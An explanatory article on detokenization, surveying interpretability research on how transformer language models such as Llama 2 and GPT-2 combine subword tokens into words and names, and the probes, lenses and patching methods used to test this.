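# Detokenization: how language models combine subword tokens into words and concepts

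## What is detokenization, and why do language models need it?

Detokenization is the process by which a language model combines several tokens into one representation of a word, name or phrase. Before the model receives text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list, and passes on one number for each. Common words usually have their own token, but rarer words are split into fragments called subword tokens, which often mean nothing by themselves. Language models can still define and translate these rarer words, so they must combine the fragments somewhere between input and output.

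Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out that Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, receives the word "northeastern" as four tokens: `_n | ort | he | astern`, where the underscore marks the space before the word. None of these tokens is "north" or "east", and `he` combines the last letter of "north" with the first letter of "east". The last token, `astern`, is an English word, but it means "behind a ship", which is not part of the meaning of "northeastern".

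### Where the pieces come from

Byte-pair encoding produces this split. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) calls it the most widely used method. The algorithm builds the list of tokens before the model's training begins, starting from single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins the pair into a new token and adds that token to the list. It repeats this, counting the new token as a unit, until the list reaches a size the designers chose, about 32,000 entries for Llama 2 and 128,000 for Llama 3. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. This merges a frequent word into a single token but leaves a rare word in several pieces.

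Tokenization is based only on counts, not on meaning, so the splits can look arbitrary, and small changes in spelling can shift them. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "Hawaii", which Llama 2 receives as two tokens (`_Hawai | i`), while lowercase "hawaii" becomes four (`_ha | w | ai | i`). "Patrolling" is split into "pat" and "rolling", which are both words but are unrelated to its meaning.

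Because the list keeps all the single characters, it can spell any text, and usually in many ways. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) uses "sampler" to illustrate this. A tokenizer might always produce `_sam | pler`, though `_sa | mp | ler` and `_s | ample | r` spell the same string. Researchers make heavy use of this freedom. They can take a word that has a single-token form, such as "table", feed the model `_ta | ble` instead, and compare what happens inside. (The same paper uses "detokenization" in its everyday engineering sense, for the conversion of tokens back into a string of characters. That is a simple lookup outside the model, and a different thing from the process described here.)

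A model that fails to combine a word's tokens makes worse predictions about what comes next. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, gave Llama 2 the word "advanced" in two artificial splits. After `_ad | vanced`, the model predicted nearly the same continuations as after the intact word, including "technology". After `_advance | d`, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet". The second split separates the stem from the ending, as a grammarian would, so a grammatically sensible split evidently does not guarantee that the model will assemble the word.

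### One word's route through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share the same structure. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, by looking it up in a table learned in training. In Llama 2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. "Northeastern" therefore enters as four vectors at four positions. At this point, the vector for "astern" is the same as it would be in a sentence about sailing.

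Each position then carries a running sum, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which it adds. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. With $h_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling, a typical layer makes two additions:

$$a_i = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = a_i + \mathrm{MLP}(a_i)$$

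The attention part consists of several attention heads working side by side, and each head copies information from other positions into the current one. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, write out the steps for GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI that researchers often dissect. Each head computes a query vector $q$ from the current position, and a key $k$ and a value $v$ from every position it may draw on. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the head's result is the weighted sum of the values:

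$$\mathrm{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v(x_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{q(x_i)\cdot k(x_j)}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the input at position $j$, $d'$ is the dimension of the head's vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. If a head at "astern" puts large weights on "he" and "ort", it adds information about those two pieces to the residual stream at "astern".

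The MLP layer, which some papers call the feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately, using two matrices with a nonlinear function between them (some models add a third matrix). Because of the nonlinearity, the layer's response to "astern" together with traces of "he" and "ort" can differ from the sum of its responses to each. Transformers process other kinds of input in the same way. A vision transformer, for example, cuts an image into small squares, called patches, which serve as tokens.

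The condition $j\le i$ in the attention formula means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At `_n`, the word could still be "night" or "nothing", and all 32 layers at that position run without any of the letters that follow. The fourth position is the first that can draw on all four pieces, and the model also uses it to predict what comes after the word. If a representation of "northeastern" forms at all, the word's last token is therefore the natural place for it.

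This is also true of names. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier work that found facts about "The Space Needle" concentrated at "le", the last token of "Needle". The model could hardly have stored facts about Seattle at "Space", because the next word might have been "Jam" or "Station". The researchers add that there are exceptions, since a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff", before it reaches "el" and "Tower".

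### Split words, names and fixed phrases

Feucht and colleagues treat three kinds of expression as single units of meaning: words split into several tokens, such as "northeastern", names such as "Neil Young", and fixed phrases such as "break a leg". No rule derives the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling", or a wish for good luck from "break" and "leg", so the model must have stored these connections in its weights during training. Kaplan and colleagues call the resulting set of words the model's inner lexicon. Other papers use "inner vocabulary" or "implicit vocabulary" for much the same idea. The inner lexicon includes many words and names that are not in the token list.

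Combining words into a phrase differs from combining subword tokens into a word in two ways. First, the parts of a phrase can still matter on their own. A model no longer needs "ort" once it has assembled "northeastern", but "Neil" and "Young" are each names, and the next sentence may well use one of them alone. Second, a phrase can have more than one meaning. "Break a leg" has the same tokens after a skiing accident as before a premiere, so detokenizing it also requires choosing between the literal and idiomatic meanings, and only the surrounding text can show which is right.

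Split words have received the most exact tests, partly because when a word also has a single-token form, a researcher can compare the assembled version with the model's representation of the intact word. "Neil Young" has no single-token form, so experiments on names and phrases need some other sign of success. Feucht and colleagues also limited their study to names that the models could already answer questions about, so it doesn't show what happens with an invented town or a person who is not famous.

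### Where the idea came from

The term comes from *Softmax Linear Units*, a June 2022 paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers were testing a change to the MLP layers meant to make individual neurons easier to interpret, and they noticed that neurons at different depths tended to do different jobs. Early-layer neurons, such as one that fires on the "ing" of "Trending", seemed to map the artificial structure of tokens onto something closer to meaning. The researchers called this "de-tokenization". Late-layer neurons seemed to do the reverse, converting words back into literal tokens for output. They called this "re-tokenization".

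Their definition of detokenization was broader than the present one, since it also covered single tokens that mean different things in different contexts, such as "die" in German and in English. They reasonably called the whole layout "very preliminary", because it rested on selected examples from models of unusual design. In a note added after publication, they were more pessimistic about judging a neuron by the texts that activate it most strongly.

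Two years later, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed detokenization as the first of four stages of inference. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they deleted single layers from GPT-2 and the Pythia research models, or swapped neighbouring layers, and compared the output with the original. For most layers, the altered models kept 72–95% of their accuracy in naming the most likely next token, but removing the first layer ruined every model's predictions. In the proposed sequence, which also draws on other measurements, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names (detokenization), and the next ones build up features of those words in context (feature engineering). Later layers turn the features into candidate next tokens (prediction ensembling), and the last ones suppress irrelevant information (residual sharpening). The version for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable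 Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the four stages as a hypothesis rather than a framework.

The idea that early layers combine tokens into words is better described as a hypothesis. The model's output collapses when the first layer is removed, but this is weak evidence that the layer assembles words. Lad and colleagues themselves treat that layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. Without it, the rest of the network receives kinds of vectors it never received in training, which would ruin the output whether or not the layer was combining tokens. Their finding that early attention heads concentrate on nearby tokens is better evidence, since assembling words requires this, although many grammatical relations are also between nearby tokens. They also acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate,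 that several stages may share a layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

Later work has tested the first stage more directly. Kaplan and colleagues recovered whole words from hidden states at the last token, including many words that have no single-token form. Kamoda and colleagues analysed the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running any text. They found that these weights favour nearby tokens and tokens that belong together, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a first layer depends on the current token alone. Busigin and Pinter intervened on single components in twelve models from eight families. In every model, attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last token, and MLP layers combine it with the information already there.

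So the first stage now has causal evidence for ordinary English words, which was missing from both founding papers. That evidence doesn't cover the opening example, "northeastern", because Busigin and Pinter's comparison requires a single-token form, which the word doesn't have in Llama 2.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that early layers also push very common tokens to the top of the model's next-token ranking. These are crude statistical guesses, and later layers overturn most of them. The model therefore seems to assemble the current word and start predicting the next one at the same depth.

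### Five ways to look inside

Apart from Kamoda and colleagues' study of weights, most of the evidence on detokenization comes from five methods. Three decode hidden states, and two interfere with the model's computation.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the tokens so far form a real word. A probe can show that the information is present, but the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that this doesn't show the model uses it. Probes also find only the categories that researchers thought to train them on.

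The logit lens needs no training. It matches a hidden state to the closest entry in the model's vocabulary, normally by applying the step that turns the final layer's output into next-token predictions. Kaplan and colleagues match against the input embeddings instead, because they want to identify the current word rather than the next one. Both versions return only single tokens, so they cannot show a word that is split into several tokens, such as "northeastern". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

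*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gets around the single-token limit by taking a hidden state from one run and inserting it into a different prompt, such as a request to repeat a word. The model then continues the prompt with text that describes what the vector encodes. When the hidden state came from the last token of "Alexander the Great", the output changed from "Great Britain" to "the Great Depression" and then to Alexander himself as the source layer got deeper. The layers after the insertion may add knowledge that wasn't in the vector, so a correct answer shows that the model can recover the name from the vector, but not that the vector contained everything in the answer.

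None of these methods shows whether the model relies on what they reveal. In the user study behind *PatchLens* (2026), several non-experts who had just tried the logit lens asked for a way to test this.

One such test, activation patching, copies a component's activation from one run into another and measures how the result changes. For instance, Busigin and Pinter ran the model on `po | or` and on `err | or`, then copied the output of one attention layer at "or" from the first run into the second. The hidden state near the end of the network shifted towards "poor". This shows that the component carries something that differs between the two inputs and affects the result. Patching can't detect anything the two runs have in common, so what the experiment can find depends on which pair of inputs is used.

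Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what is lost. Lad and colleagues used a coarse form of it when they deleted whole layers. The resulting damage can understate a component's role, because later layers sometimes make up for the missing part. It can also overstate that role, because the removal can disrupt all later processing for reasons that have little to do with the component's normal function, as probably happened when they removed the first layer.

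## How can researchers tell that a word has been assembled?

If a model assembles "northeastern" at its last token, the hidden state there should differ from the state after a meaningless string of fragments. A method that turns hidden states back into text should also return the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues tested both predictions. Feucht and colleagues unexpectedly found another sign, that the separate fragments become harder to read at the last token. Both groups studied Llama 2 7B, so their results can be compared layer by layer.

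### Words against nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 distinct English words that Llama 2 receives as two, three or four tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among the words, keeping each token in the kind of position it came from. The "ing" of "directing", for example, could only end a nonword. Without this rule, a probe could have scored well using only the fact that "ing" never starts a word.

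The probe was a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each layer, the researchers stored the last-token hidden states of 80% of the items, labelled as word or nonword. The probe classified each remaining item by the labels of the four stored states closest to its own. Because the probe has no weights to train, it can succeed only if the states of words already lie close to one another and apart from those of nonwords.

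In the first layers the probe did little better than chance (50%). Its accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed the same pattern.

The probe might have reached 89% just by detecting familiar neighbours, since the tokens of a real word appear next to each other in ordinary text far more often than shuffled tokens do. To check this, the researchers repeated the test at the penultimate token of words with at least three tokens, such as the "h" in `un | h | appiness`. "Un" and "h" also come from a real word, so a signal for familiar neighbours should show up there too. The probe reached only 61%, which suggests that most of the difference between words and nonwords appears only once the word is complete.

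The control is imperfect because the model has one fewer token of context at the penultimate position, which would also weaken a familiarity signal. Some assembly may also happen before the end of a word. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to follow words through a model and found that it often forms a shorter piece before the full word. With "Layla", which is split into `L | ay | la`, they could read out "Lay" at the second token after the first layer, but "Layla" at the last token only at the fifth layer. Partial words like this could account for some of the 11 points by which the penultimate token beat chance.

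The probe misclassified the real words "Unitarianism" and "killy" as nonwords, and the nonwords "quadruropic" and "nonwith" as words. Kaplan and colleagues report that the words it missed were often rare and complex, and that the nonwords it accepted typically resembled real words. Such errors would be expected if the model had learned its inner lexicon from exposure. They also tested the probe on nonwords from a linguistic database, designed to look plausible to people, and it separated these from real words even more easily. They take this as a sign that their shuffled nonwords had not made the task too easy.

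But a probe with two labels can't show that the model represents any particular word, because it would score just as well if the model attached the same "known word" signal to every word it recognised.

### Reading a split word back as a single token

To test whether the hidden state identifies the word, Kaplan and colleagues used words that have a single-token form. They took each such word of more than three characters in a corpus of Wikipedia articles and split it at random into two to five tokens. For example, "cats" became `ca | ts`. They also gave the model the 100 preceding tokens from the article as context.

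They then applied the logit lens, using the input embeddings. Leaving out any rescaling, a word $w$ counts as recovered at layer $\ell$ if

$$\arg\max_{v \in V}\; e_v \cdot h^{\ell}_{\text{last}} = w,$$

where $h^{\ell}_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the word's last token, $e_v$ is the input embedding of token $v$, and $V$ is the model's whole token list. So the state at "ts" has to match "cats" better than it matches any of the other 32,000 or so tokens, including "ts" itself. A random guess would almost never succeed. The embedding of "ts" also holds nothing about the "ca" before it, so a match means that information from the earlier position has arrived.

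Recovery began to rise after layer 4, was high from layer 8 and passed 80% at layer 15, then declined. (The paper's figure caption puts the peak a layer or two later.) The researchers suggest that the decline begins when the model switches from processing the current word to predicting the next one, which is plausible because the same position has to do both. Overall, 93.2% of words were recovered in at least one layer. This count is lenient because each word has 32 chances to match, but with so many wrong candidates, an accidental match is still very unlikely.

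A more serious worry is that a model can sometimes guess the rest of a word from its first fragment and the 100 tokens of the article before it. But when the researchers removed this context, the rates were only slightly lower, so the fragments were enough in most cases. The curve also hardly changed when they repeated the test on words split before "ing", "ion" or "est" using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths.

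For the words it covers, this experiment gives the clearest evidence of the three, because it identifies the exact word and the researchers know the right answer in advance. But all of these words appeared as single tokens throughout the model's training. The experiment shows that Llama 2 can map an unusual sequence of tokens onto a word that already has its own embedding, which "Northeastern" does not.

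### Repeating a word that has no token of its own

For words that the tokenizer always splits, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes. They ran the model on the word in its context, took the hidden state at the word's last token and inserted it in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". They counted a success only if the model generated the whole word, token by token. The model has to do this from one vector, placed where it normally receives a single token's embedding, and it never received such vectors as input during training.

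Llama 2 repeated the word in 64% of cases using hidden states from layers 5 to 7. The rate rose steeply from about layer 3 and fell again after layer 7. Across all layers, the model repeated 77.4% of the words at least once. Llama 3 8B and Yi 6B did better on this cumulative measure.

The vector may represent the word as a unit, which is the natural interpretation, or it may hold the earlier tokens separately, as a list that the model then repeats. Kaplan and colleagues' 64% result can't rule out the second possibility because they did not test random token sequences in the same way.

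Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, ran such a control, though for names and with Pythia and Phi models. Instead of a written prompt, they used a vector, trained separately for each layer, to make the model generate a name from the hidden state of the name's last token. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. The researchers then trained new vectors on random three-token sequences from the same texts, each ending at the end of a word. Phi-2, one of the best models on names, reproduced only 9% of these sequences. If last tokens only stored the tokens before them, Phi-2 should have reproduced many more.

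This control also has a weakness, because the model can use what it knows about a name to fill gaps. Once it has generated the first part of "Mandelbrot", it needs little further information to produce the rest, whereas its training doesn't help it finish a random sequence. Some of the gap between 65% and 9% may come from the decoding run and not from the original hidden state. When Morand and colleagues also let the model see the original sentence while it decoded, exact matches with Phi-2 rose from 64% to 93%. They conclude that the last token does not, in general, store the entire name. It seems to hold enough information to identify many names but often not enough to spell them.

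*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a more general objection to *Patchscopes* and similar methods. It reports that, on some tasks, decoded descriptions of a hidden state add nothing to what a model could work out from the input text alone. This matters less for the repetition test than for most uses of these methods, because the second prompt doesn't contain the original text and the word can only come from the inserted vector.

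### The pieces become harder to read

Feucht and colleagues started with the idea that the hidden state at the last token of a name might also encode the earlier tokens, as if the state at "Wars" contained some encoding of "Star". To test this, they trained linear probes to predict nearby tokens from a hidden state. Each layer had a separate probe for the current token, the next token, and each of the three previous tokens. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a single matrix, so it can detect only information that the model has encoded in a simple form. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection.

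Feucht and colleagues first tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2 completes correctly, such as one about which continent Mount Passel is in. At the last token of the subject, the probes for the current and preceding tokens lost accuracy sharply in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens in the same prompts. They call this drop token erasure, and according to their project page it occurs around layer 10. They also found it in 500 Wikipedia articles, at the last tokens of names and of multi-token words such as `inter | mitt | ent`. The same drop occurred in Llama 3 8B.

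On ordinary text, probes also become less accurate at identifying the current and previous tokens, but only gradually through the layers. Erasure is a faster drop in this accuracy. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of a name.

When a name consisted of a single token, the probes could still identify the token before it nearly 100% of the time, more often than at tokens outside names. Earlier tokens therefore become harder to identify because they belong to the same name, not because the name is the subject of a factual sentence.

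The researchers also considered whether the probes' training data contained too few names. Token sequences from inside and outside the names were about equally rare in the training sample, with a median of zero occurrences for both. The effect remained after the researchers removed the few common sequences.

### Turning erasure into a score

If a sequence's tokens fade together, perhaps the model treats the sequence as a unit. Feucht and colleagues built a score on this idea. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the drop, between layer 1 and layer $L$, in the probability that a probe reading the state at position $t$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$:

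$$\delta(t,i) = P_{p_i^{(1)}}\!\left(t+i \mid h_t^{(1)}\right) - P_{p_i^{(L)}}\!\left(t+i \mid h_t^{(L)}\right)$$

They set $L = 9$. For a sequence of $n$ tokens running from position $p$ to position $q$, the erasure score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}$$

The first term, $\delta(q,0)$, measures how much the last token's own identity fades. The other two terms add up the drops for the tokens one and two places before each token in the sequence. A drop counts toward $D_{\text{in}}$ if the earlier token lies inside the sequence, and toward $D_{\text{out}}$ if it lies before the start. The score therefore rises when tokens inside the sequence fade and falls when tokens before it fade. Dividing by $2n+1$, the total number of drops, makes sequences of different lengths comparable.

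In the phrase "the guards were patrolling", the tokenizer splits "patrolling" into `pat | rolling`. Here $n = 2$, so there are five terms. The probabilities in this table are made up for illustration.

| State at | Token to predict | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Sign | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rolling | rolling | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | + | +0.70 |
| rolling | pat | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | + | +0.70 |
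| rolling | were | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | − | −0.10 |
| pat | were | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | − | −0.05 |
| pat | guards | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | − | +0.05 |

The contributions add up to 1.30, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.26. When "rolling" is scored on its own with the same numbers, "Pat" lies outside the sequence, so the method subtracts its drop of 0.70, which prevents it from cutting a word in half. The score is then $(0.70 - 0.70 - 0.10)/3$, or about −0.03.

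To segment a document, the algorithm scores every run of tokens, from single tokens up to the full text, and sorts the runs by score. It accepts the highest-scoring run, then the next highest that doesn't overlap with anything already accepted, and continues until the segments cover the document. In the example, it would accept "patrolling" before either of its halves, and would then reject "rolling" and "were pat" because they overlap with it.

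On a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring segments for Llama 2 were "dramatic" (0.582) and "twists" (0.555), both of which the tokenizer splits. "Low bass" came next, at 0.415. The algorithm left "compositions" and "percussive" split. It also grouped ", and fast whole" as a segment, but scored it only 0.016.

For any sequence of two or more tokens, three of the formula's terms concern tokens before the sequence. A two-token sequence has five terms, so only two measure fading inside it, and fading alone can bring the score to 0.4 at most. Yet the two-token "storm", one of the best-scoring items for Llama 2, has an average of 0.716. The rest must come from earlier tokens becoming easier to read between layers 1 and 9. Feucht and colleagues noticed that probes sometimes get better at tokens outside a word, and this was part of their reason for the negative sign.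 But the sign means that a high rank can depend nearly as much on the surrounding text as on the word, and most of the top-ranked sequences occurred just twice.

### An attempt to list the inner lexicon

Feucht and colleagues then ran the segmentation on 500 Wikipedia articles and kept every multi-token segment that appeared more than once. This gave 1,808 sequences for Llama 2 7B and 892 for Llama 3 8B. There is no official list of the words a model treats as units, so they checked the results against two stand-ins: multi-token words, found by splitting the text at spaces, and names, found by standard language-processing software.

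For Llama 2, 44.9% of the recovered sequences were words (30.6%) or names (14.3%). The true share is somewhat lower if one-word names such as "Kuwait" were counted in both categories. On text from the Pile, words and names together come to 37.6%, though the paper gives 29.7%, which matches its figure for words alone. For Llama 3, the share was about 5% on Wikipedia and 3% on the Pile.

Recall, the share of multi-token words in the articles that the method found, was 1.6% for Llama 2 and 0.1% for Llama 3. Replacing layer 9 with layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 lowered recall for Llama 2 to 0.2% or 0.3%, while the share of recovered sequences that were words hardly changed.

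The researchers attribute the different results for Llama 3 to its token list, which is four times as long. More words have their own token, so the units left to assemble are longer, and the recovered sequences include "gold medalists", "thank you for your understanding" and chunks of program code. This can explain why the list of recovered sequences contains fewer words, but not the lower recall. Recall counts only the words that Llama 3 still receives in pieces, and the method missed nearly all of those.

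Some other entries suggest that the score responds to stock text as well as to units of meaning. For Llama 3 on Wikipedia, they include "External links", "may refer to:" and "1992 births", which are standard parts of an article's layout. Others stop in the middle of a word, such as "an unincorpor". For Llama 2 on the Pile, a row of 72 equals signs ranked fourth. A model may well process such a row as one unit, and Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a real unit of this kind from an error of the method. The results therefore can't be used as a list of the inner lexicon. The evidence for the erasure itself is stronger, since the probes found it at the last tokens of words and names in both models without using the score.

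### Does losing the pieces show that a whole was formed?

The word "erasure" overstates the evidence. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, different token sequences lead to different hidden states at the last token, except in cases that have probability zero under ordinary random initialization and training. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any of the six models they tested. They argue that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. The state at "astern" therefore still depends on the "ort" two places earlier, whether or not probes can read it.

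Their theorem guarantees little about whether the model can use the information a state preserves. It counts two states as different however close they are, and in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B the closest pair was just 0.001 apart. The researchers did build an algorithm that recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from GPT-2's hidden states, but it worked forward from the first token and had the state at every position, so it never had to extract "ort" from the state at "astern". The model's attention heads read hidden states mostly through linear maps, much as the probes do. So a piece that a linear probe can't find is probably also hard for later layers to use, even if a trace of it survives.

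The theorem also applies to the split-word experiment. `_ta | ble` and `_table` are different token sequences, so their last-token states almost surely never coincide. The assembled state can come close to that of the intact word, so researchers have to decide how similar the two states must be to count the word as assembled.

Even in the weaker sense, fading pieces have more than one possible explanation. The model might combine them into a word, or it might drop them early as it begins to predict the next token. The single-token names count against the second explanation, because the preceding token stays readable there. The timing fits the first, since Patchscopes works best on states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2, and the pieces fade at roughly the same depth. But Kaplan and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues measured different sets of words. A more direct test would apply both methods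 to the same words and check whether the words that Patchscopes recovers are also those whose pieces fade.

Erasure can't show which word or name the model formed, or whether the model had already stored it. Feucht and colleagues restricted their analysis to known names. If the tokens of an invented town's name were erased as quickly as those of a real one, erasure would indicate that the model groups tokens, not that it has found an entry in its inner lexicon.

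A successful readout identifies the word, but the model may not use it. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model uses the recovered word by removing the word's direction from the hidden states and checking whether the model then did worse at its task. None of the experiments described above includes such a test.

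### Does a failed readout show that a word is missing?

Kaplan and colleagues suggest, with due caution, that the 22.6% of words that Llama 2 never repeated might not be in its inner lexicon. Later in the paper they adopt this as a working rule when choosing words to add to the token list. In the notation of Mehta and colleagues, with the test restricted to the last token, a word $w$ is in the lexicon if

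$$S_w = \bigvee_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{Match}\left(y^{\ell}_{\text{last}},\, w\right)$$

is true. Here $L$ is the total number of layers and $y^{\ell}_{\text{last}}$ is the text the model generates from the last token's state at layer $\ell$. The symbol $\bigvee$ means "or", so a match at any single layer is enough. A word is out if all the layers fail, but they all fail or succeed with the same prompt, the same place of insertion and the same demand for an exact spelling.

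Requiring an exact spelling is a strict test. Morand and colleagues found that when their models failed to reproduce a name, the output was usually close to it in meaning. They also note that their scoring would count "New York City" as a failure if the text had "NYC". A model that produces a near synonym has clearly formed some representation of the whole name, even though it can't reproduce the exact spelling from that one vector.

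Patchscopes may also fail because of where it inserts the state. As used here, it feeds a state from the middle of the network into the bottom, where the layers normally receive embeddings. The layers that would have come next might be able to use the state's representation of the word even if the first layers can't. This could be one reason the readout gets worse after layer 7 while the word/nonword probe, which works within one layer at a time, is still improving.

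Busigin and Pinter raise a similar doubt about their own measure, which scores a split word by the cosine similarity between its last-token state and that of the intact word, near the end of the network. A split word whose state differs from the intact word's might still work properly in later computation, but the measure would count it as a failure. Among the fifth of split words with the lowest similarity, Llama 2 still made the same top prediction for the next token as after the intact word 24% of the time, compared with 78% in the highest fifth. Some of the 24% is surely coincidence, since many different words can precede "the" or "of", but low similarity clearly doesn't always mean a different prediction.

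There is also evidence that some words are missing from the model's lexicon. Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency in the Pile predicts successful decoding better than its number of tokens does, as it should if the lexicon is learned from exposure. The rare words that the nearest-neighbour probe misclassified as gibberish are further evidence. However, frequency would also help the decoding run complete a half-readable name, so the frequency result can't show how many of the failures are due to missing words.

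Researchers could estimate the share of false failures by running the Patchscopes test on artificially split words, which the model certainly represents because each has a single-token form. Kaplan and colleagues tested such words with the logit lens, and 6.8% never matched in any layer. The model may have failed to assemble these words, or the lens may have failed to find them, but the model had a representation of each one in either case. Some of the 22.6% are probably in the inner lexicon as well.

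## How does attention gather the pieces of a word?

GPT-2 receives "sapiens" as two tokens, `_sap | iens`. To assemble the word, an attention head has to copy information about `_sap` to the position of `iens`. It has to attend more to nearby positions, because an unrelated "sap" may appear earlier in the text. It also has to attend more to tokens that belong together, because the preceding token is often a separate word.

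Kamoda and colleagues found both preferences in the first-layer weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Because they worked mainly from the weights, their results don't depend on the choice of example sentences.

### Splitting the attention score into six terms

In later layers, the score for how well a query matches a key is hard to take apart, because its inputs already mix information from many sources. In the first layer the input is simple. At position $i$ it is the token's embedding, $e_i$, plus a vector $p_i$ that GPT-2 has learned for that position, one of 1,024. A rescaling step called LayerNorm then divides this sum by its standard deviation, $\sigma_i$. (LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and applies some learned constants, which the researchers folded into the weight matrices.)

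For any one head, the query and key matrices combine into a single matrix $W$, and the constant part of the query contributes a vector $b$. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. Kamoda's group tested which ones matter by leaving out one term at a time, recalculating the attention weights of heads 1 and 7, and measuring how much the weights changed.

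| Term | Depends on | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i W e_j^\top / \sigma_i\sigma_j$ | current token and earlier token | larger |
| $p_i W p_j^\top / \sigma_i\sigma_j$ | current position and earlier position | larger |
| $b\,p_j^\top / \sigma_j$ | earlier position only | larger |
| $b\,e_j^\top / \sigma_j$ | earlier token only | larger |
| $p_i W e_j^\top / \sigma_i\sigma_j$ | current position and earlier token | smaller |
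| $e_i W p_j^\top / \sigma_i\sigma_j$ | current token and earlier position | smaller |

This model divides each score by 8 (the square root of the head's dimension), and the softmax raises $e$ to the result. Terms that add up in the score therefore multiply in the weight. If, to use made-up numbers, a position gains 16 points because its token belongs with the current one and another 16 because it is next to it, either advantage alone multiplies the position's weight by about 7, but the two together multiply it by about 55. The `_sap` directly before `iens` can then outweigh both the "sap" in the maple passage and an unrelated neighbour.

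### Which tokens belong together

The first term in the table gives every pair of tokens an affinity, which differs between heads. Kamoda and colleagues fixed `iens` as the current token and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by this term. In head 7, `_sap` came first and `Al`, which would make "Aliens", came second. The table below gives more of their examples.

| Current token | Head | Earlier tokens, with rank |
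|---|---|---|
| `iens` | 7 | `_sap` (1), `Al` (2), `_al` (5) |
| `tarian` | 4 | `Liber` (1), `_Liber` (2) |
| `yo` | 7 | `Tok` (1) |
| `_Korea` | 7 | `_North` (1), `North` (2), `_South` (3) |
| `_Einstein` | 7 | `_Albert` (1), `Albert` (2) |
| `_chloride` | 7 | `_aluminum` (1), `_copper` (3), `_sodium` (7) |

The same term links the pieces of split words and the parts of names and chemical terms. But these examples are selected successes, and the published lists omit the ranks where the match formed no recognisable expression.

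For a broader test, the researchers counted bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. For each current token, they checked whether the tokens that often precede it in the corpus also have high affinity scores. They measured this with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a real predecessor scores higher than a token that isn't one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over all current tokens, head 7 reached 0.88, followed by head 11 at 0.81 and head 6 at 0.79.

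Four of the twelve heads fell below 0.5, including head 1 at 0.40. Its affinity is highest for earlier tokens identical to the current one, so at `iens` it gives a higher score to another `iens`, which doesn't help assemble "sapiens". Not every head fits one type. Head 4 also ranks `_sap` first for `iens` and matches `tarian` with `Liber`, but its average is only 0.69.

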